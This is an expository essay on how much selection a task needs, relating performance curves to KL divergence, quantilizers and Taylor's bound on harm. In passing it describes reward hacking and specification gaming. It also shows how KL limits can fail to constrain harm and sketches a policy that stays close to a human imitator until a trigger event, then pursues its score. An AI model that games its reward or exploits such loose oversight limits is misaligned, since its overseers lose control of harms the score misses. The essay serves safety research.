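# Estimating how much selection a task needs from curves of performance against divergence

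## Selection, divergence and the question the curves answer

Designers can get better results from an AI system by choosing among its outputs. For example, a language model writes a hundred programs, a test suite ranks them, and the user sees only one from near the top. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Both methods change the system's distribution of outputs, and researchers can measure how far the new distribution diverges from the original. A performance curve plots performance against this divergence and shows how much selection is needed to reach a given level of performance.

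The amount of selection a task needs matters because some safety arguments hold only for weak selection. They start from a trusted source of behaviour, such as a human worker or a well-studied model, and show that mild selection among its outputs cannot make harm much more frequent. The guarantee weakens as selection gets stronger. A designer who relies on such an argument can therefore use only a limited amount of selection, and some tasks may need more.

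### Halving the base distribution

The base distribution consists of the outputs or actions that a trusted model or human would produce before selection, with their probabilities. The score is the number used to rank them. Suppose a model has eight equally likely answers to a question, with scores of 1 through 8. Without selection, the average score is 4.5.

Quantile selection keeps only the best fraction q of the base distribution and draws at random from it. With q = 1/4, only answers 7 and 8 remain, each with probability 1/2, and the average score rises to 7.5. Best-of-n draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the average score is 6.86. A bad answer can still be selected if all four draws are bad, although the probability of selecting answer 1 is only 1/4,096.

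Each bit of selection halves the fraction of the base distribution that remains. Keeping the better half is 1 bit, keeping the best quarter is 2 bits and keeping the best eighth is 3. In general, keeping the best fraction q is log2(1/q) bits, so 20 bits means keeping roughly the best one in a million.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed the unit in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to measure how strongly a mind, or any other process, steers the world towards what it prefers. He took the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then calculated the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes therefore takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. When outcomes are not equally likely, a probability replaces the fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes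 it as the default probability of doing as well as this. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, expresses the measure in percentiles, so a state at the 50th percentile has one bit and a state at the 75th has two.

Yudkowsky's number measures a single outcome, whereas bits of selection describe a procedure. Selecting from the best quarter of the eight answers takes 2 bits of selection and returns either answer 7, which has 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, or answer 8, which has 3. So any answer the procedure returns has at least 2 bits on his measure.

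Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that the number of bits depends on the default distribution, which is also true here. One commenter noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default is the whole problem. Altair concedes that there is not always an objective choice. This is a serious problem for a general theory of optimization. It is less serious for a safety argument, where the designer deliberately picks the base distribution because people know something about how often it does harm. Still, bits measured from different base distributions are not comparable. A strong model may produce by default an output that a weaker one produces once in a thousand tries. That output is worth about 10 bits measured from the weaker model and almost none measured from the stronger one.

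A second complaint in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is that a ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another. A performance curve shows this difference. In the eight-answer example, the first bit of selection adds 2 points to the average, the second adds 1 and the third adds 0.5, so the curve flattens. Had seven of the answers scored 1 and the last one 100, the same three bits would have added about 12, 25 and 50 points, and the curve would have steepened.

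### KL divergence

Reinforcement learning does not discard a fixed fraction of outputs, so there is no obvious q to describe its strength. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

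Quantile selection makes every surviving output 1/q times as likely (apart from ties at the cutoff), so the average logarithm is log2(1/q), the same as the bits of selection. Best-of-n changes the probabilities of different outputs by different factors. With eight answers and n = 4, answer 8 becomes 3.31 times as likely, answer 1 falls to 1/512 of its old probability, and the average logarithm is 0.90 bits.

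| Procedure | Average score | KL divergence (bits) | Largest increase in any answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 4.5 | 0 | 1 times |
| Best half | 6.5 | 1 | 2 times |
| Best-of-4 | 6.86 | 0.90 | 3.31 times |
| Best quarter | 7.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| Best eighth | 8 | 3 | 8 times |

Best-of-4 has a higher average score than the best half and a smaller KL divergence, but it multiplies the probability of its top answer by more. A limit on harm depends on the largest factor by which any answer's probability is multiplied, and this maximum can be higher even when the KL divergence, which is an average, is lower.

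Many papers compute the KL divergence of best-of-n from a short formula, log(n) − (n−1)/n in nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is an upper bound, though earlier papers had claimed it was exact. In the eight-answer example it gives 0.92 bits instead of 0.90. The approximation is good when the model has so many possible outputs that the same one rarely turns up twice in n draws. It can greatly overestimate the divergence when there are few. Beirami and colleagues take a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most double the good answer's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit and gives 8.56 bits at n = 1,024.

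They also describe plots of expected reward against KL divergence as the usual way to compare alignment techniques. They want a small divergence because a model that stays close to its starting point keeps the abilities it had there. A designer worried about harm reads the same plots with a different concern.

### Why anyone would cap selection

A score may leave out some of what the designer wants. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Real cases have been milder. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners that maximized its score by driving in a small circle to hit a single boost, without finishing the race. Simulated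 creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over.

Weak selection seldom turns up outputs like these, because they are rare in the base distribution. A random pick from the best tenth of a human trader's ideas will usually be a decent, ordinary trade. But if some bizarre strategy scores well because of what the score leaves out, a search through billions of possible strategies is likely to find it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in language models, where strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n is vulnerable when the score is accurate only on typical samples from the model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls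 the result a "winner's curse", in which true quality first rises with selection and then declines.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the extreme case of this worry. It models an agent that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong objective defined over outcomes, and gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe while random or simple behaviour stays safe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Even getting a change accepted would take considerable skill, so an agent acting at random is unlikely to do substantial harm. Marklund and colleagues also prove that constraining capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes as well as safe ones. A cap on selection is meant to do the same, but the designer still has to find the right amount.

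### Taylor's bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the institute, gave one answer in 2015. A quantilizer uses quantile selection, which means it ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. Taylor's bound limits the damage a quantilizer can do through anything the score omits. The proof takes two lines. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) any non-negative cost.

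1. The quantilizer either drops an action or raises its probability by a factor of at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every a.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives: expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under p.

A system that picks from the top 10% of actions therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The proof holds whatever c is, so the designer does not have to list the possible harms or estimate how they relate to the score. The designer needs only some assurance that the base distribution rarely causes those harms.

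A bound this general is pessimistic. Suppose one output in a million is harmful and the system selects the best-scoring hundredth of the distribution. If the harmful outputs are the highest-scoring ones, that hundredth contains all of them, and the rate of harm rises by the full factor of 100, to one in ten thousand. If harm is unrelated to score, the rate stays at one in a million however hard the system selects. A designer who cannot tell which case applies has to plan for the worse one.

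Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal for this kind of promise. Among all methods of choosing actions that keep expected cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function, the q-quantilizer achieves the highest expected score. Because a cost function can put all of its cost on a single action, the promise holds for every cost function only if no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Raising the best action's probability to that limit, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1, maximizes the expected score, and this is the same as quantile selection. So when a safety argument caps the factor by which any action's probability may increase, no method can achieve a higher expected score within the cap than quantilizing.

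Carey spells out several conditions for the guarantee. If a system gives any probability to an action that the base distribution never takes, its possible loss has no limit. The guarantee also depends on drawing the action at random. Many methods instead add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to a score, then choose the single action with the highest total. When there is a continuum of actions, each has probability zero under the base distribution, so a method that always picks one of them loses the guarantee.

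The base rate in Taylor's bound must also count only harms, without subtracting benefits. Carey splits true performance into the score and a hidden remainder, and supposes that the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k. If the remainder is never positive, a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. If the remainder can be hugely positive or hugely negative, that guarantee fails, and only plain imitation of the base distribution still has one. This is because the base distribution can have a small average hidden loss when large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and selection might preserve the harms while losing the benefits.

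Repetition can increase the amount of selection. A system that selects from the best eighth of its actions on two separate occasions can make a particular pair of actions 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely, which is 6 bits rather than 3. If the harm could lie in the combination, the rate of harm and the amount of selection must both be measured over the whole sequence. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and the bound serves a similar purpose here, as a limit against which a designer can judge a real system.

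### From a harm rate to a budget

The limit follows at once. Let the cost be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other, so that expected cost is just the rate of harm. If the base distribution does harm at rate h, quantile selection raises that rate to at most h/q. To stay within a tolerated rate t, the designer needs 1/q to be no larger than t/h, and so

permitted selection = log2(t/h) bits.

If the base rate of harm is one in a million and the designer tolerates one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100 and the permitted selection is log2(100) = 6.64 bits. The designer may select from the best hundredth of the base distribution, but not from a smaller fraction. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a tenfold change in either rate changes the permitted selection by only 3.32 bits. If the base rate already exceeds the tolerated rate, no selection is permitted.

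The required selection is the least selection at which the performance curve reaches the target level of performance. The designer finds the target on the vertical axis, follows it across to the curve, and reads the required selection off the horizontal axis below. The designer then checks whether it is more or less than the permitted amount.

If the average output of the best 1 in 32 meets the target, the task needs 5 bits, which is below the 6.64 permitted, so the designer can go ahead. If meeting the target takes the best 1 in 1,000, the task needs 9.97 bits, and the bound on harm rises to 1 in 1,000, ten times what the designer was prepared to accept.

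## What mathematics predicts about the gain from selection

How much selection a target needs depends on how quickly the performance curve rises, and we can work out much of this mathematically before running any experiments. If the score measures exactly what the designer wants, the curve's rise depends on how widely scores spread under the base distribution and, above all, on how quickly high scores become rare. If the score is only a proxy, true performance can fall while the score keeps rising.

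### A bell-shaped score

Let the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Write z for the cutoff that quantile selection applies, counted in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) for the height of the standard bell curve there. The integral of x·φ(x) from z upwards equals φ(z), and dividing by the fraction kept turns this into an average:

gain from keeping the best fraction q = σ·φ(z)/q.

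For the best half, z is 0 and φ(0) is 0.399, so the gain is 0.80σ.

For best-of-n, the highest draw lands at x when one draw lands there and the other n−1 fall below it. If Φ(x) is the share of the distribution below x and φ(x) is its density, the expected gain is σ times the integral of n·x·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(n−1). *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* uses the same integral and notes that it has a closed form only up to n = 5. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values up to n = 200. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which stays within 0.01 of every value in the last column below. All gains are in units of σ.

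| Bits | n | Mean of the best 1/n | Added by the last bit | Expected best of n draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.27 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.65 | 0.38 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.97 | 0.32 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 64 | 2.51 | 0.26 | 2.34 |
| 7 | 128 | 2.75 | 0.24 | 2.59 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.97 | 0.22 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 512 | 3.18 | 0.21 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.37 | 0.20 | 3.25 |
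| 11 | 2,048 | 3.56 | 0.19 | 3.44 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.74 | 0.18 | 3.63 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 3.91 | 0.17 | 3.80 |

The first bit of selection adds more to the gain than the tenth through thirteenth combined, because the e^(−z²/2) in the bell curve makes the number of bits grow roughly with the square of the cutoff. Ten bits give a gain of 3.37σ. Doubling that gain takes about 35.5 bits in total, or keeping the best one in 50 billion.

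### A ceiling for every method

The table covers two methods and one shape of score. A more general argument limits the gain from every method, including reinforcement learning. It relies on the exponentially tilted distribution, which multiplies each output's base probability by e^(βs) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here s is the output's score and β > 0 sets the strength of the tilt. Tilting shifts probability smoothly towards higher scores without eliminating any output.

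Let p be the base distribution, T the tilted one and μ any other distribution that a selection method might produce. Write Z for the average of e^(βs) under p, so that T = p·e^(βs)/Z. With natural logarithms:

1. The definition of T gives log(T/p) = βs − log Z for every output.
2. Averaging both sides over μ gives KL(μ‖p) − KL(μ‖T) = β·(average score under μ) − log Z.
3. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping KL(μ‖T) leaves: average score under μ ≤ (KL(μ‖p) + log Z)/β.

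This is the entropy inequality, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves an equivalent statement the same way. Now count scores from the base distribution's mean, so that the average score under μ is the gain. For a normal score, log Z is β²σ²/2, and the inequality becomes

gain ≤ KL/β + βσ²/2.

It holds for every positive β, so the designer may pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is β = √(2·KL)/σ, and the result is

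gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).

Tilting a normally distributed score reaches this limit exactly. This shifts the distribution up by βσ² without changing its width, and the KL divergence is β²σ²/2.

The ceiling implies that any method needs a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats to achieve a gain of Δ. A gain of one standard deviation needs at least 0.72 bits, two need 2.89, three need 6.49 and six need 26.

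Suppose a model's answers to a question average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the target is 85. The required gain is 2.5σ, so any method needs a KL divergence of at least 4.51 bits to reach the target. Best-of-98 reaches it at 5.19 bits, and quantile selection needs 5.96. Here σ must be the standard deviation of scores among answers to the same question. Selection can raise the score very little if those answers are nearly all alike, even if the model's average score varies greatly from one question to the next.

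The minimum divergence needed for a given gain can also be checked against a safety limit. KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability rises. If a designer may raise no output's probability by more than a factor of 100, as in the earlier example with 6.64 permitted bits, the gain on a normal score cannot exceed 3.03σ. Quantile selection, which is optimal under that limit, gains 2.67σ. If the task needs 4σ, the designer can rule out the plan without drawing any samples.

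### Scores with other tails

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, states that the ceiling holds for scores that are not normal when they are sub-Gaussian under the base distribution, meaning that log Z is at most β²σ²/2 for every β. Roughly, extreme scores must be at least as rare as under a bell curve. Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed this ceiling. Raising it requires a base distribution with a wider spread or a fatter tail of high scores.

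The σ in this condition can be much larger than the standard deviation, and confusing the two can lead to a large overestimate of the divergence a task needs. Suppose the base model passes a task once in a thousand attempts, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The standard deviation of its score is 0.032, and using that as σ in the formula gives an estimate of about 500 nats for reliable success. The divergence actually needed is log(1,000), or 6.9 nats. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.27, more than eight times the standard deviation, because a rare pass lies so far above the average.

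#### Bounded scores

Any score confined to an interval is sub-Gaussian, with σ no larger than half the interval's length, so the ceiling applies, but it may be a poor guide to the curve's shape. In the pass-or-fail example, each bit of quantile selection doubles the success rate, starting from 1 in 1,000. The rate reaches 51% at nine bits and 100% at 9.97 bits. Unlike the curve for a bell-shaped score, this one keeps getting steeper until it reaches 100%, where it stops rising.

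A system can also reach 100% by drawing outputs until one passes. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence of this procedure is exactly log(1/q), where q is the pass rate. The number of attempts varies, but the output is a random draw from those that pass, so the procedure is equivalent to quantile selection.

Mroueh considers bounded scores unrealistic for most learned reward models, whose last layer can output any number. Pass/fail tests and checkers do produce bounded scores.

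#### Exponential tails

If the score follows an exponential distribution with standard deviation σ, the best fraction q lies above σ·ln(1/q), and the average score above any cutoff is the cutoff plus σ. The gain from quantile selection is therefore σ·ln(1/q), or 0.69σ per bit, however many bits are used. Ten bits gain 6.93σ, about twice as much as with a normal score of the same standard deviation.

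Mroueh's bound for such tails, called sub-gamma, adds a term proportional to the divergence: gain ≤ σ√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c describes how slowly the tail falls. For the exponential distribution, c equals σ. The linear term overtakes the square-root term as the divergence grows.

#### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if its high values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Log Z is then infinite for every β, so no tilted distribution exists and the entropy inequality gives no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the stronger result that, with a heavy-tailed score, for any chosen level and any KL divergence above zero, some distribution has an average score above that level and a smaller divergence.

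The construction puts a tiny probability on enormous scores. If a score exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, the average score is 2, and scores above 10,000 occur once in 100 million draws. Raising that frequency to once in 1,000 draws increases the average to about 22, with a KL divergence of 0.015 bits. If scores above a million are instead made to occur once in 100,000 draws, the average is the same, but the divergence is only about 0.0002 bits.

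A gain can require a lot of selection even when the KL divergence is near zero. In the first version, 999 outputs in 1,000 are no better than before, and the whole gain comes from rare, high-scoring outputs whose probability has risen by a factor of 100,000. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the tails fall at least exponentially, limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain, and the gain approaches zero as the divergence does.

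They also tested two real reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. In a search for unusually high-scoring strings, even the best one would have raised a policy's average score by only about 0.02 if used 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A model with a limited input length has a maximum score, so its scores cannot strictly have a heavy tail, but they could still behave as if they did over the range that matters. The results support using the square-root ceiling for these two models. Both are small by current standards, and the results do not carry over to scores such as money earned, where a few outcomes can be far larger than the rest.

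### The KL divergence of best-of-n

To place best-of-n on these curves, a designer needs its KL divergence. The usual formula, log n − (n−1)/n, has a short derivation.

Each output can be given a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores below it. If scores never tie, the rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The highest of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the highest draw's rank is therefore n·u^(n−1). Since the base density is 1, this is the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output of rank u. The factor is n at the top and close to zero at the bottom.

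The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs, which is log n + (n−1)·(average of log u). For these outputs, uⁿ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average natural logarithm of such a number is −1, so the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore log n − (n−1)/n nats. For large n, this is less than log n by about 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

The formula is only an upper bound because its derivation does not hold exactly when outputs can tie. Mroueh's version of the proof shows why. If one answer covers a band of ranks, best-of-n still favours the upper end of the band, but every rank in it yields the same answer. Merging ranks in this way can lower the KL divergence but never raise it (the data-processing inequality).

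In the earlier example with one good and one bad answer, the good answer covers every rank from 1/2 to 1. Best-of-n fails only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The exact divergence is therefore 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability. At n = 10 this is 0.99 bits, while the formula gives 2.02.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the error. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. With δ at one in a billion and n at 1,000, that is a negligible 0.002 nats. The error matters more when answers are short or predictable. If the best answer has probability ε, the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε) once n is well above 1/ε, while the formula keeps rising. When they gave the language model Gemma 9B prompts like "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula loose at n of about 20. They propose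 an estimate that also uses the base probability of the output best-of-n selects, and it follows the true value closely in their tests.

Any error in the formula overestimates the KL divergence of best-of-n. A plot that uses the formula would then place best-of-n too far to the right, and the KL divergence a designer reads off it for a given target would be too high.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

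Rearranging step 2 of the proof above shows that the average score under μ equals (KL(μ‖p) + log Z − KL(μ‖T))/β. Among distributions with the same KL divergence from the base, the average is therefore highest when KL(μ‖T) is zero, which means that μ is the tilted distribution. Tilting thus traces the frontier, the highest expected score that any method can reach at each KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that this optimum is unique. They also show that if a method within the same KL limit has an average score ε below the optimum, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most βε. A method with a small enough shortfall therefore produces nearly the same outputs as tilting.

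With the eight equally likely answers scored 1 to 8, best-of-4 averaged 6.86 at 0.90 bits. Tilting averages 6.89 at the same divergence. The best half averaged 6.5 at 1 bit, where tilting reaches 6.99. A normal score gives a similar picture, with gains again in units of σ:

| KL divergence (bits) | Quantile selection | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.03 (n = 4) | 1.13 |
| 3.60 | 1.85 | 2.07 (n = 32) | 2.23 |
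| 8.56 | 3.09 | 3.25 (n = 1,024) | 3.44 |

Best-of-n achieves 91% to 95% of the possible gain for every n in the earlier table. Quantile selection comes last because it is optimal under a different constraint, a limit on how much any output's probability can increase.

The ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence is the tilted distribution. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that maximizing the penalized score then amounts to finding the distribution closest to it, in KL divergence, that the network can represent. Researchers can also approximate tilting without any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does so by sampling 8,192 responses per prompt and giving each a weight proportional to e^(βs). This approximation cannot follow the curve beyond 13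 bits, because that is the KL divergence from the sample when all the weight is on one response.

Best-of-n can also fall well short of the frontier. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The rarest output scores far higher than the others, but best-of-4 often returns the middle one. Best-of-4 raises the average score from 0.086 to 0.239, while tilting raises it to 0.318 at the same divergence, so best-of-4 gets about two-thirds of the possible gain. Best-of-n stays visibly below the frontier here until n is about 50.

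The paper's remedy is to draw n outputs and choose one at random, with probability proportional to e^(s/λ), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. For any fixed λ, the distribution of the chosen output approaches the tilted distribution with β = 1/λ as n grows, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Smaller values of λ select more strongly and need more draws.

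More general results hold for long outputs. Yang and colleagues consider a model that generates m tokens independently, with a score that adds up over the tokens. They let n grow as e^(mδ), which allows a KL divergence of δ nats per token, and prove that the divergence between best-of-n and tilting, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. Real language models do not choose each token independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, with a score that adds up over neighbouring contexts, so the agreement between the two methods does not require independent tokens.

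We can learn little from either theorem about the values of n that people use. At 0.1 nats per token, an answer of 500 tokens would need e⁵⁰ draws, or about 5 × 10²¹. Many scores are also not sums over the parts of an answer. For example, a single wrong line can make a whole program fail. A divergence per token that goes to zero can still add up to a large divergence over the whole answer.

For a moderate n, the evidence comes from special cases and simulation. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when an output is a single draw and no two scores tie, best-of-n and tilting coincide exactly only if there is a maximum score and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on randomly generated base distributions and scores. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the methods never exceeded 0.01 for any n up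 to 1,000. With fewer than ten, it stayed below 0.5, which still allows gaps like the one in the three-output example. A designer can therefore treat a best-of-n curve as close to the frontier when the model has many possible answers and no small group of rare ones holds most of the value.

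## Why the measure of divergence matters for a safety limit

Researchers usually plot performance against KL divergence, but Taylor's bound on harm depends on the ratio cap, the largest factor by which selection raises the probability of any output. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few outputs become hundreds of thousands of times as likely. A designer who reads a KL divergence off a curve and compares it directly with the permitted selection may approve a plan that the bound does not cover.

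### One harm under three limits

Suppose one output in a million from the base distribution does a particular harm. Keeping the best 13.5% of outputs makes each kept output e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely, so the ratio cap is 7.39 and the KL divergence is 2 nats. The chi-squared divergence, another common measure, is the average of this factor over the new distribution's outputs, minus 1, which here is 6.39.

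For quantile selection, these three numbers carry the same information because every survivor has the same factor. For other methods, they can carry different information, and a limit on one may guarantee far less than a limit on another. Let h be the harm's base probability and x its probability after selection.

A ratio cap of c gives x ≤ c·h, since no harmful output can become more than c times as likely. With a cap of 7.39, the harm happens at most 7.4 times in a million.

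For the two divergences, sort all outputs into harmful and harmless. Merging outputs in this way never raises a divergence, so the divergence between the merged distributions must also lie within the limit. The chi-squared divergence between them is (x − h)²/(h(1 − h)), which gives

x ≤ h + √(χ²·h(1 − h)).

With a chi-squared divergence of 6.39, x can reach 0.0025, or 0.25%.

The same step for KL divergence gives

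x·ln(x/h) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − h)) ≤ KL.

This has no neat solution, but solving it numerically with a limit of 2 nats shows that x can reach 0.179, or about 18%. Harmful outputs are then 179,000 times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of that factor is only 12.1, and weighting it by the 17.9% of outputs that are harmful gives 2.16 nats. Harmless outputs are slightly less likely than before, which subtracts 0.16, leaving a total of 2 nats.

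| Limit | Highest rate if the base rate is one in a million | Highest rate if the base rate is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 7.39 | 7.4 in a million | 7.4 in a trillion |
| Chi-squared divergence of 6.39 | 0.25% | 2.5 in a million |
| KL divergence of 2 nats | 18% | 8% |

A better proof could not lower these maximums, because for each one there is a distribution that reaches it. Under the KL limit, making the harm a million times rarer in the base distribution reduces the worst case by only about half.

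A KL limit strict enough to guarantee safety on its own would rule out nearly all improvement. In the earlier example, the base rate is one in a million and the tolerated rate is one in ten thousand, so a ratio cap of 100 is enough, and it allows a gain of up to 2.67σ on a bell-shaped score. To give the same guarantee, a chi-squared limit would have to be 0.0098. Since the gain from any method is at most σ√χ², that limit allows no more than 0.10σ. A KL limit would have to be 0.00036 nats, which allows no more than 0.027σ.

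KL divergence can still rule a plan out, as it did for the 4σ target earlier. If a plan passes that test, the designer then has to find the cap for the particular method.

### The price of a gain of two standard deviations

Suppose the score is bell-shaped and the target lies 2σ above the base average. Three methods reach it at different prices.

Tilting with β = 2/σ shifts the whole distribution up by 2σ at a KL divergence of 2 nats, the smallest that can produce that gain. An output z standard deviations above the base average becomes e^(2z−2) times as likely. That factor is 7.4 at two standard deviations, 55 at three and 2,981 at five, and it has no upper limit. Best-of-27 also gains 2.00σ, with a KL divergence of ln 27 − 26/27 = 2.33 nats, and makes no output more than 27 times as likely. Quantile selection has to keep the best 5.8% to achieve the same gain. Its KL divergence is ln(1/0.058)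 = 2.85 nats, and it makes no output more than 17.2 times as likely.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Ratio cap | Worst-case harm per million outputs, from a base rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 2.00 | 53.6 | none | 2,950 |
| Best-of-27 | 2.33 | 12.8 | 27 | 27 |
| Best 5.8% | 2.85 | 16.2 | 17.2 | 17 |

The last column shows the case where the harmful outputs are the highest-scoring ones. In that case, they begin 4.75σ above the base average. After tilting, they begin only 2.75σ above the new average, and 0.295% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

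Tilting has the lowest KL divergence of the methods but is the most dangerous under a ratio cap, while quantile selection has the highest KL divergence and is the safest under a ratio cap. Best-of-27 has the lowest chi-squared divergence.

The choice of measure can change which methods a designer accepts. If the designer tolerates 20 harms in a million, the permitted selection is log2(20) = 4.32 bits. Of the three methods, only quantile selection, which takes the best 5.8%, meets this requirement, because best-of-27 has a worst case of log2(27) = 4.75 bits and tilting has no worst-case limit. All three would pass if the designer used KL divergence instead, which is 2.89 bits for tilting, 3.37 for best-of-27 and 4.11 for quantile selection.

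The correction is easy for best-of-n, where the worst case is log2(n) bits. The same limit applies to any procedure that draws n outputs from the base distribution and returns one of them, because an output can be returned only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Soft best-of-n picks among the draws at random with a preference for high scores, so it approximates tilting while keeping the limit.

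Reinforcement learning offers no such shortcut. If the score has a known maximum, exact tilting also caps how much any output's probability can rise, at a factor of about 3,000 in this example if no output scores more than 5σ above the average. But a trained network may not match the tilted distribution, and the outputs whose probability has risen most may be too rare in the base distribution to appear in any ordinary sample.

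### Measuring from an imitation

So far we have assumed that the designer trusts the base distribution. In practice, the designer may trust human behaviour but have only a model trained to imitate it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system can stay close to such a model and still end up far from human behaviour.

KL divergence depends on direction, which is part of the problem. Training an imitator reduces the divergence of the human's behaviour from the imitator's. This penalizes the imitator for giving too little probability to what the human does, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something the human never does. Suppose the human never takes some action and the imitator, being uncertain, gives it a probability of 1%. A system that copies the imitator exactly then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but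 infinite KL divergence from the human.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized Bayesian imitator. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the human behaves and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits.

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted the human well. Modify it so that it makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and afterwards predicts behaviour that achieves a near-maximal score.
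2. If E has never happened, the two versions have made identical predictions, so no data so far can favour one over the other.
3. The modified program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These extra bits describe E, the score and the search for a high-scoring policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation), along with a number that sets how high the score must be.
4. The imitator therefore keeps a weight of about 2^−Δ or more on the modified versions. A system that waits for E and then pursues the score diverges from the imitator by only about Δ bits, over its whole lifetime.

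The divergence is small when the event E is simple to describe, and even with much more training data, some simple events will not yet have occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

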